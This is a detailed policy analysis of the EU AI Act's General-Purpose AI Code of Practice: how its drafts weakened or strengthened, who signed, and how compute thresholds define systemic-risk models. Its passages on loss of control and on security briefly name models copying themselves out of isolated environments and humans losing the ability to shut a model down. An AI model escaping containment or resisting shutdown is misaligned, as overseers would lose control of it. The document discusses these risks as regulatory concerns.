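The second draft had three layers: broad commitments, more specific measures, and performance indicators with numerical targets. One suggested indicator would have required companies to monitor at least 75% of their most serious risks in three or more ways after release. Another checked only whether a company had written down a procedure for each commitment. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) dropped all the indicators, and its drafters wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. This spared companies some routine compliance work, but it also removed a simple way for the AI Office to show that a company had fallen short.

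The number of commitments for second-tier providers also fell, from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text. This drop is a poor measure of how much the code weakened, because the drafters merged many commitments without deleting their contents.

### The drafters and their timetable

The AI Office selected 13 independent experts to chair four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The selection criteria included expertise and having no financial interests. Nine of the 13 wrote the safety chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) by Malta's data-protection authority, the IDPC. They included model providers,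 smaller companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society organisations.

| Step | Date | Written responses |
|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | Closed in September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024, comments by 28 November | 354 |
| Second draft | Comments by 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025, comments by 30 March | Not given |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None invited |

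The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, so the final text was about ten weeks late. Providers then had 23 days to study it before their duties began.

Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. The official feedback form, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), allowed 2,000 characters for each comment on a transparency or copyright measure, but only 500 for comments on the list of systemic risks or on risk assessment. Participants could also attach documents.

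The drafts are useful evidence of which requirements companies resisted, although softening a draft does not weaken the law itself. The second draft is especially useful because the drafters explain, in boxes, what they changed and who had complained.

### When outsiders must test a model

The code's first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. The draft named the AI Office and third-party evaluators as possible testers. The passage did not specify how much testing was sufficient, but it contained no exemptions.

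The second draft introduced large exemptions from outside assessment. A provider would need outside assessment of a risk only if it "cannot provide sufficient evidence" that its model added nothing to the danger from models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A company with a strong safety team and reassuring test results could have avoided outside assessment altogether. The drafters explained that providers had called strict mandates premature, because outside evaluation was such a young field, and had feared that testing would become a system of pre-approval. Other participants had asked for stricter rules than the first draft contained.

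The third draft reversed the default by requiring providers to obtain outside assessments before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that thought the draft was much weaker in other respects, welcomed this change because it made it harder for providers to exempt themselves. The law firm Slaughter and May reported in *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* that some technology industry bodies called the requirement "burdensome". A think tank called interface wanted to require outside assessment in every case unless a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

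In the final text, "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must test the model unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one or the provider searches for evaluators and fails to find any. The code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days, which matches the four weeks that interface had proposed. But the drafters kept the exemption for similarly safe models, which interface would have removed.

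The requirement became weaker between the first and second drafts and stronger after that. A provider can no longer avoid outside evaluation by citing its own expertise. But the final text is narrower in one respect than the third draft, which called for outside "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations". Only the evaluations are now compulsory, so outsiders must test what the model can do but don't have to examine whether the provider's overall judgement of the risk makes sense.

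### Which risks companies must assess

The second draft listed five risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic. Four remain in the final text in revised form: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The fifth, "large-scale, illegal discrimination", is no longer on the compulsory list. Non-discrimination now appears with privacy, the environment and economic security among the examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they consider what other systemic risks their models might pose. A signatory must still consider discrimination, but if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, it need do nothing more about it.

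The wording on catastrophic risks became clearer and slightly broader. The second draft described loss of human oversight as an "inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI". The final version refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and an evaluator can test each of those three abilities. The entry on weapons now covers accidents as well as attacks. It also covers help that makes an attack more damaging, not only help that makes one easier to attempt.

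The rules for judging these risks, by contrast, became weaker. The second draft would have required each company to define an unacceptable level for every risk it identified, where possible on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". Under the final text, each company sets its own tiers, with no common scale. This may be the most important loss in the drafting process, because it weakens the duty that ranks first for preventing catastrophes. The drafters had no agreed scale to adopt, but a commitment to work towards one would have given the AI Office something to build on.

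The AI Office had suggested in the second draft that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines, since "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for companies that don't sign the code. The list stayed in the code, which protects it from a quick change by the Commission but lets non-signatories dispute whether it applies to them.

### What companies must report and publish

The text weakened most clearly on publication. Under the second draft, signatories would have published, "at a minimum", their safety frameworks and their model reports "or similar documents", with sensitive passages removed. This was already a concession to providers, who had objected that publishing model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The drafters wrote that they had "eased disclosure requirements" in response.

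The third draft called for publication only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The final text keeps that condition, worded as "if and insofar as necessary", and companies need to publish only summaries. They need not publish even a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. The company itself first judges what is necessary, and outside researchers will have trouble challenging that judgement without seeing the documents.

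The drafters kept more of the requirements for reporting to the AI Office, but removed anything that looked like a request for permission. The second draft made the model report due on the day of release and encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. The final text omits that encouragement and lets some companies send the full report up to 15 business days late. The drafters had already dropped a requirement from the first draft that the report match the material used in the company's internal decision. Some respondents had warned that legal departments would start requiring strict approval before staff could research risks. That worry is plausible, and a regulator would learn little from documents that lawyers had shaped from the start.

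Several smaller changes also affect how much the AI Office and the public can find out:

| Subject | Second draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's review of its own framework | At least every six months | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are signs of a problem | Weaker |
| Near misses | Reporting "encouraged" | Data needed only where connected to a serious incident | Weaker |
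| Whistleblowers | A separate commitment, with reporting channels | Non-retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture | Weaker |
| Incident records | Kept for 12 months | Kept for five years | Stronger |
| Findings of outside testers after release | Publication after a 60-day notice period, as a possible indicator | Companies normally cannot delay publication beyond 30 business days | Stronger |

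EU law protects whistleblowers whether or not the code repeats those protections, so the change on whistleblowers matters less than it appears to. The change on near misses matters more, because the experts surveyed in 2024 had assumed that incident reporting would include them.

### How secure a model must be

The second draft would have committed signatories to protecting unreleased model weights "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark", the third of five security levels defined by the American research organisation RAND. The third draft kept this level as a minimum ("at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent") and pointed to levels 4 and 5 as higher goals.

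In the final text, each company must instead "define a goal that specifies the threat actors" it intends to withstand. There is still a minimum, because the goal must cover insiders and the ten-person criminal team described in the previous section. The code now cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance that companies can compare themselves with. A general reference to "other expected threat actors" replaces the explicit path to higher levels. A company whose model would interest a foreign intelligence service should include that service in its goal, but the code no longer specifies the level of protection this would require.

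Two other changes weakened the chapter. Both earlier drafts also protected unreleased algorithmic insights, the technical knowledge that lets a developer train a better model for the same money. The detailed measures in the final text concentrate on model weights, although a thief who obtained those insights could build a dangerous model without stealing one. The second draft called for "frequent security reviews by an accredited third party", whereas the final text calls for outside reviews when a company's internal expertise is inadequate.

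The final text is weaker on outside attackers with large resources but stronger on insiders, including AI models. The second draft required background checks and staff training. Samwald and colleagues added isolated environments to stop models from copying themselves elsewhere, checks for tampering with training data and periodic tests of employees' integrity. Companies may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This is reasonable for firms with unusual computer systems, but it gives the AI Office more to dispute.

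### The charge that companies had too much influence

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, alleged in 2025 that large AI companies had privileged access to the drafters. That spring, lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to object that the third draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They said this rewrote what Parliament and the Council had agreed.

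The Commission's own description of the process, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, partly supports the first charge. Everyone in the plenary, the full body of participants, could join working-group discussions and comment in writing. But the Commission offered dedicated workshops to model providers and representatives of member states, while the chairs only "plan to invite" civil society organisations and companies that build on other firms' models to additional sessions.

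The chairs responded in the opening statements of the drafts that they were independent, had no financial interests in the outcome and had consulted hundreds of participants from industry, academia and civil society. They also published reasons for many of their changes, which is more than legislators usually do. Their independence addresses the suspicion that they favoured companies for personal gain, but it doesn't show that companies and their critics had equal opportunities to persuade them.

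Providers objected to publishing model reports, to sending reports before release and to strict mandates for outside assessment, and the second draft made concessions on all three. Later changes reversed much of the concession on outside assessment, and the final text set firm deadlines for incident reports, which the second draft had not. These later changes suggest that companies did not control the drafting.

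Companies also had a less visible influence because the code is voluntary. A code that no leading developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission and done little for the public, so the drafters had to consider whether companies would accept each measure. Equal numbers of workshops would not have removed that pressure. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented the result as a selling point when she urged companies to sign. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs," she said, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

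The lawmakers' complaint is the better supported of the two. The Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes effects on fundamental rights, but the final code no longer requires every signatory to assess large-scale discrimination. Supporters of the shorter list can reply that a systemic risk must also be specific to the most capable models, and that much weaker software can discriminate at scale. The dispute has little direct effect on catastrophic risk, since the three catastrophic risks stayed on the list throughout.

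### The charge that the code exceeds the Act

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act.

This argument applies most strongly to outside evaluation, because Article 55 does not mention it. Recital 114, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, refers to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". Opponents of a mandate conclude that each provider may choose between the two. The drafters took "appropriate" to mean that some cases call for outside evaluators, and said the criteria in the second draft were in line with that interpretation. Both readings are defensible, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle which is correct.

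The Commission responded mainly by confirming, with the AI Board, that the code is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). This does not rebut Meta's argument, because following the code can be enough to meet the legal duties even if the code contains measures that the law does not strictly require.

Because signing is voluntary, however, the code cannot add to the legal duties of a company that refuses. Meta still has to comply with Article 55, but it is free to show that it can do so with fewer or different measures. Its objection is therefore a reason not to sign, and would count against the AI Office only if the Office treated the code as compulsory.

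The two charges can both be partly right, because they concern different parts of the text. The drafters went beyond the text of Article 55 on outside testing, but retreated from their earlier position on publication, discrimination and common risk levels. The final safety chapter makes the duties considerably more demanding and much easier to check than Article 55 alone does.

### Who has signed

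On 1 August 2025 the European Commission announced the first 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. By April 2026 the Commission's list had 28 names, plus xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as a partial signatory. By September 2026 eight small organisations were no longer on it and one had joined. The Commission's page gives no reason for the removals.

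The European Commission's page listed 21 full signatories of the code in September 2026. The best known were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 were Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI had signed only the safety chapter.

The length of the list is a poor guide to its importance, because the safety chapter applies only to the 5 to 15 or so providers of second-tier models. Most small signatories took on no safety work by signing. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not sign. The last three and Mistral, which did sign, were the four companies that failed on risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. The code therefore covers most of the leading American developers but not several companies whose published safety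 practices looked weakest.

xAI's choice is the reverse of what one might expect from a company that wanted to avoid the heaviest obligations. It accepted the ten safety commitments and declined the chapters on transparency and copyright. For those two subjects, it must demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means".

A company that signs no part of the code must work from the broad terms of Articles 53 and 55, choose its own methods for meeting all its duties and persuade the AI Office that they are good enough. Suppose such a company takes 20 days to report a death linked to its model. A signatory that took this long would have missed the code's ten-day deadline. The non-signatory could argue that 20 days was not "undue delay" in the circumstances, and the AI Office would have to answer that argument under the statute. The office might well use the code's deadline as a yardstick,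 but it could not cite the deadline as a rule.

Signing the code gives providers more predictability, because the Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to it (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). This saves both sides effort, but it also makes any gap in the code more serious. If the AI Office checks only what the code contains, a signatory has little reason to report a near miss that the code does not require it to disclose.

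### Why following the code does not prove compliance

The Act gives a legal presumption of compliance only to companies that follow harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal. The code went through a different process, and its statement of objectives states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

The European Parliament's researchers observed in October 2026 that the Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. By then the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU.

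A harmonised standard for general-purpose models would probably take years. The first standard for high-risk systems appeared nearly three and a half years after the Commission requested standards in May 2023. At the same pace, one for general-purpose models requested at the end of 2026 would arrive in 2030. The third draft of the code described it as a possible "bridge until the adoption of a harmonised standard", and the code may have to fill that role for several generations of models.

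The lack of a legal presumption in companies' favour has some benefit for safety. The AI Office can challenge a model as too dangerous even if the company has followed every measure in the code, without first having to rebut a presumption. An outdated standard would still protect companies from that challenge. However, cautious companies may spend heavily on following the code and remain unsure whether they have done enough.

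### When the code can change

The third draft provided for "regular review by the AI Office and the Board" under Article 56 but gave no date. The AI Office may also encourage updates to reflect new technology, emerging standards, changes in society and newly recognised systemic risks. The final safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, requires companies to reassess their own frameworks at least once a year but sets no timetable for its own review. In September 2026 the European Commission's page still offered the July 2025 text and announced no revision.

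Some parts of the code can keep up with technical progress without being rewritten. Many measures require the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what most leading companies already do. As evaluation methods improve, signatories must therefore use better ones. But the deadlines, the definition of the criminal team and the list of four risks stay fixed until somebody rewrites them. A budget of €1 million may buy a much more capable attack in 2028 than it did in 2025, especially if AI models help the attackers.

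How the code is interpreted can also change what companies do. Signatories must read the safety chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office. They have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to promote consistent application of the code. The taskforce could equally adopt a strict or a lenient reading of when publication is "necessary", and a lenient one would let companies publish less without any change to the text.

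A formal revision would face another obstacle, because the third draft recognised that signatories would have to sign any update. A company loses nothing by signing a looser version, and it can decline a stricter one, though it would then have to prove compliance by other means. The AI Office could still tighten the code, but it would risk losing the companies whose participation makes the code useful.

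## Guidelines and compute thresholds: who is covered

The code of practice sets out what the provider of a second-tier model should do, but it does not define which companies count as providers or which models belong in the tier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover both. The Commission published them on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code and fifteen days before the duties began. It had consulted the public for a month and heard from member states through the AI Board, but neither Parliament nor the Council voted on the text.

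### What counts as a general-purpose model

The Act's definition requires a general-purpose model to display "significant generality" but sets no numerical threshold, according to the statutory text quoted in the Commission's consultation draft, posted online by Open Future (2025). The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The European Commission says that training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that much computation. A large model may still fall outside the definition if it has one narrow use, and a versatile model below the threshold may fall inside it.

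The draft set the compute threshold at 10^22, and exceeding it created a presumption. The final version raised the threshold tenfold and turned the presumption into an "indicative criterion", according to a law firm's comparison of the two texts, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The draft was never law, so the change removed no existing duties. The same change made today would be a rollback and would require only a new version of the guidelines.

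Even the higher threshold covers many models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, knew of at least 324 that had probably crossed it by May 2025 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). But developers of models at this level need only the documents and copyright policy that Article 53 requires, so the threshold affects small developers far more than it affects catastrophic risk.

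### When a company becomes a provider

A company takes on the duties when it first makes its model available in the EU, as a download, through a cloud service or inside a finished product. The European Commission also counts internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. The Act does not cover models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

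A developer that kept its strongest model for its own researchers could claim that exclusion. The AI Office could reply that the model is essential to the developer's products if it writes their code. The dispute could matter a good deal, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and its developer can lose control of it.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts a model someone else trained becomes a provider only if its changes used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Such a provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original used, the guidelines set substitute thresholds, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.

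The one-third threshold is high. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1-405B, whose weights anyone can download. A company modifying that model would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 operations to become a provider, more than it takes to put a new model in the second tier.

Retraining a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of that. A company that did so and published the result would normally have no obligations under the one-third rule, although it had made the model more dangerous. The AI Office has some room to act against the company, because the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indicator of such a change. Still, the Commission's FAQ presents the figure as the rule, and a company that had relied on it could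 fairly object to enforcement.

### The open-source exemption

Article 53 exempts providers of open-source models from most of its paperwork if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model and the provider does not charge for it. To qualify, the provider must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model.

The exemption for open-source models ends at the second tier, so developers' duties increase sharply at 10^25 operations. Suppose one developer releases an open-source model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and another releases one trained with 1.1 × 10^25. The first needs only a copyright policy and a training summary. The second must meet every duty in Articles 53 and 55, including risk assessment before release, unless the Commission accepts that its model is an exception. The two models could be equally capable, so the duties of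 open-model developers depend almost entirely on how the Commission counts training operations.

### Counting to 10^25

The 10^25 presumption applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu. The guidelines count computation used to generate synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. They also count the original model's computation when a provider shrinks a model by *distilling* it (training a smaller model to imitate it) or *quantising* it (storing its weights less precisely), according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

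This rule is sensible because a distilled model can inherit much of the original's ability with a fraction of the computation. It works best when one company makes both models, because a company that distilled a competitor's model through its public interface might not know how much computation the competitor had used. The count also excludes computation used after training, so a model that works through a problem at length before answering can do more than one would expect from its training figure.

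Outsiders have trouble checking how much compute a model was trained with. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had reached the threshold of 10^25 operations, and 22 more that it could not rule out. Developers often publish too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch estimated many figures from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B above the threshold, at 1.5 × 10^25, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. The AI Office can demand the real figure from a company, but it must first identify which companies to ask.

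### Three ways to move the line without a new law

The Commission used the guidelines to set the boundaries described above, and it can redraw them in the same way. The guidelines can change what counts as computation, as a modification or as placing on the market, but not the figure of 10^25, because it is in the statute.

The Commission is reviewing that figure and would need a delegated act under Article 51(3) to change it. The same power lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators of capability, so it could introduce capability tests without a new law.

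The third route is for the Commission to designate individual models below the compute threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used for training, the results of capability tests and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. These criteria make a popular model easier to designate than an obscure one, although an obscure model may be just as useful to someone planning an attack.

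A model can leave the tier through the same article. If the provider of a model above the threshold persuades the European Commission that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, the extra duties end when the Commission notifies the provider. If the argument fails, the Commission treats the duties as having applied since the model met the threshold, so a provider that stops complying while it waits is taking a risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can also ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the decision.

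Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of second-tier models and keep it up to date, which would let outsiders see which models have entered or left, but not why. Providers send their notifications and requests for reassessment through EU SEND, a platform that keeps them confidential, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If the Commission repeatedly decided in providers' favour, the tier could shrink considerably without critics being able to examine the arguments behind those decisions.

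### How fast the threshold drifts

The line can also lose its effect if nobody touches it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly developers learn to reach the same ability with less computation. They combined 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

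*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from extra computation and *b* is the quality of the training methods. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and *k* averaged 0.168. For *C* to stay constant while *b* rises by 0.297, ln *F* must fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. The computation needed therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or roughly six, every year.

At that rate, a result that took 10^25 operations when the Act entered into force in August 2024 took about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later and 2.8 × 10^23 in August 2026. The number of operations needed would fall below 10^23, the guidelines' threshold for treating a model as general-purpose, in early 2027.

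Models at 10^25 in 2024 were roughly as capable as GPT-4, which people have used for years, so this example isn't alarming in itself. The same arithmetic is more worrying for a new ability. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations is the first that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. At sixfold annual progress, another developer could build an equally capable model with less than 10^25 operations about fifteen months later. The law would not presume that the second model carries systemic risk, and its developer would have no duty to look for the ability unless the Commission designated the model.

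The estimate of sixfold progress is very uncertain, as the table shows. The table's first column gives the factor by which the computation needed falls each year.

| Yearly gain | Basis in Ho and colleagues | A 10^25 result after one year | After two years | Time for a 10^26 result to fall below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowest estimate | 10^25 | 10^25 | Never |
| 4 | *k* from Llama 2 models only | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
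| 6 | Central estimate | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 9 | Models with the best methods at each date | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 13 months |
| 50 | Highest estimate | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 | 7 months |

Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*, which is based on three families of four Llama models each. Ho and colleagues also assume that methods improve equally fast at every scale, which they lacked the data to test. A forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, puts the rate about ten times higher than their central estimate, but its interval is also wide. A gain of zero seems implausible after the past two years, but the evidence supports "within a year or two" better than any particular month.

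Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from the calculation. This drift comes from better training methods, so the rule that counts the original model's computation does not slow it.

### Growth in the other direction

Bigger training runs push more models over the compute threshold, even as better methods let some capable models stay under it. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that the computation used in the largest runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. On that trend, about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure ranged from about 10 under less favourable assumptions about investment to about 80 under more favourable ones. Epoch concluded that any law based on a fixed threshold would come to cover a large number of models unless the threshold was raised over time.

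These two trends are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions, and which way it should move depends on what the tier is for. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and on that basis the threshold should rise as the frontier advances. The European Commission expects the list of covered models to change with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation". But if the aim is to cover models that can do a particular kind of harm, the threshold should fall as efficiency improves, because a model that helps someone make a nerve agent is just as dangerous when more capable models exist.

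For some risks, adaptation is a good argument for a standard of danger that changes over time. Software companies can patch the flaws that one generation of models finds, so the next model with the same skill can do less damage. There is no equivalent patch for most pathogens. For catastrophic risk, the case for a fixed standard is stronger, although the Act's definition leans towards a changing one.

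### How much one digit matters

People who argue for raising the threshold usually assume that leading models are now far above it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this case on 30 November 2026 against a proposed American threshold of 10^25 operations. He put leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher, and warned of costs to smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

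Four days later, Anthropic published data that cast doubt on this account. Its chief science officer was responding to an OpenAI proposal on how to pace development (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train. That total includes the later stages of training, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A commenter there guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26.

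A threshold of 10^25 would cover a good part of the frontier, while one of 10^26 would miss most of a leading developer's models for the year. A threshold of 10^27 might cover no models at all. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI is the only company that some people thought had completed a run of that size, and the claim is dubious. Such a run would occupy a company's chips for months, and developers have found cheaper ways to improve their models.

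Older data show the same sensitivity. Epoch AI gives numerical compute estimates for 25 of the 33 models on its 2025 list. Only two of the 25, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, exceed 10^26, and Epoch calls the Claude estimate speculative. A delegated act raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would have removed the other 23 from the presumption without amending Article 55.

### Raise the number, keep it or replace it

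The best argument for raising the threshold is that the AI Office has limited time. The more second-tier models there are, the less time it has for each, and if it is busy with models two generations old, it may miss a more important one. Sacks's point about smaller developers is weaker. The European Commission estimated that training a model with 10^25 floating-point operations costs tens of millions of euros, so few companies reach that level by accident, though the cost will fall.

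If the threshold is too low, the provider of a harmless model has to notify the Commission and argue for an exemption, which costs money and perhaps takes some months. If it is too high, the provider of a dangerous model may not have to notify anyone, and the public depends on the Commission to notice the model and designate it. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would greatly weaken the rules and, given the evidence from Anthropic, looks like a serious mistake. A faster procedure for exempting models that have clearly fallen behind would reduce the AI Office's workload at much less risk.

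Anthropic had called 10^26, the threshold in California's law, a starting point for regulation, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. The recommendation carries some weight because companies rarely ask for rules that cover more of their own products.

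The main attraction of capability tests is that they address drift, which keeping the 10^25 threshold does not. Article 51 already makes capability the legal test, with computation only creating a presumption. A capability test would cover efficient models that needed little training, and would reflect improvements that don't show up in computation. Epoch AI's rough estimates put Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet at almost the same training compute, but 3.7 Sonnet scored 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index and 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, according to Radar Digital.

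Using tests as a trigger also has weaknesses. A provider can estimate its computation before training begins, but it can't know a test result until the model exists, and by then the duties on security should already apply. Benchmarks also go out of date. Ho and colleagues note that most saturate within months or years, meaning the top models all score close to the maximum. And if providers run the tests themselves, a company that runs poor tests gets lighter duties.

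*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed keeping the compute threshold for now and adding capability as an optional alternative. The danger is that if only providers can choose the capability test, it can remove low-scoring models from the tier but never add high-scoring ones. Capability tests would add protection if the AI Office or independent evaluators ran them on promising models below the threshold and used the results to designate some of them. The Commission can do this under the existing Act, but it needs people who can run the tests and a way to identify which models to test, since the providers of those models have no duty to notify it.

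Company size is the simplest alternative to administer. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Spending on that scale is much harder to hide or miscount than the computation used for one model. A rule based on size would also cover everything a large developer builds, including models it does not release, and would exempt small companies.

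The main flaw of a size test is that it exempts small companies, even though efficiency gains make it easier for them to build a dangerous model. If a new firm with 50 employees built a model as capable as last year's best, a size test would ignore it until the firm grew. The Act's second tier applies to models rather than companies, so replacing the compute threshold with a size test would require Parliament and the Council to amend it. A size test would work better as an addition, automatically covering large developers while the 10^25 FLOP presumption still applied to everyone else.

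## Postponement: the arguments for and against more time

Even a provider whose model clearly belongs in the second tier benefits if its duties, or the penalties for breaching them, start later. When European companies began asking for more time in 2025, the Act already delayed fines for all providers until a year after their duties began, and allowed two years to bring existing models into line. The Commission then promised to be patient with companies that signed the code of practice.

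### The delays built into the Act

When the Article 55 duties began on 2 August 2025, they applied to almost no model in use. Article 111(3), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, requires the providers of models released before that date only to "take the necessary steps" by 2 August 2027. All 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of those that had probably passed 10^25 operations came out before August 2025.

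Even so, this delay leaves fairly little catastrophic risk uncovered. People have used these models for well over a year, stronger ones are now available, and companies will probably have retired many of the older ones before the deadline. Open-weight models are an exception because nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. But their developers can do little about those copies now, with or without a legal duty.

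Updates are a bigger problem. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines apply the later date to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle", so a developer could argue that a much stronger version, built on a base model it released in July 2025, is still the old model. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, sets out two easier cases. If the original and the modified version both reached the market before the cut-off, both get the extra time, and if both came later, neither does. A strong version released in 2026 would fall between these cases, because only the original came before the cut-off.

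The year without fines left more risk uncovered, because it included new models at the frontier. The main releases were:

| Month | Release |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI), days after the duties began |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI), Gemini 3 (Google) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) |
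| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), for selected organisations only |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), a model of the same class for general use |

During the year without fines, the Commission could already decide which models belonged in the second tier. What it lacked was any means of forcing a company to hand over documents, open a model for testing or change it. Until August 2026 the AI Office could only "engage informally with providers", according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

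The Office used the year for what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers report on their safety work and officials suggest improvements. The dialogues are its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and it planned to continue them after August 2026. The year without fines may therefore have made little difference to companies that cooperate, but it mattered more for those that refused to sign the code. The Commission warned them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, but they could have ignored any request until August 2026 without risking a fine.

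The promise to signatories added little to this, since the AI Office couldn't fine anyone at the time. On one page, the European Commission states that if signatories have not yet carried out every commitment, the Office "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". In its FAQ on signing the code, it says only that the Office "will not necessarily" treat such gaps as broken commitments. The promise could matter later if a company under investigation cites it to excuse something it did in 2025.

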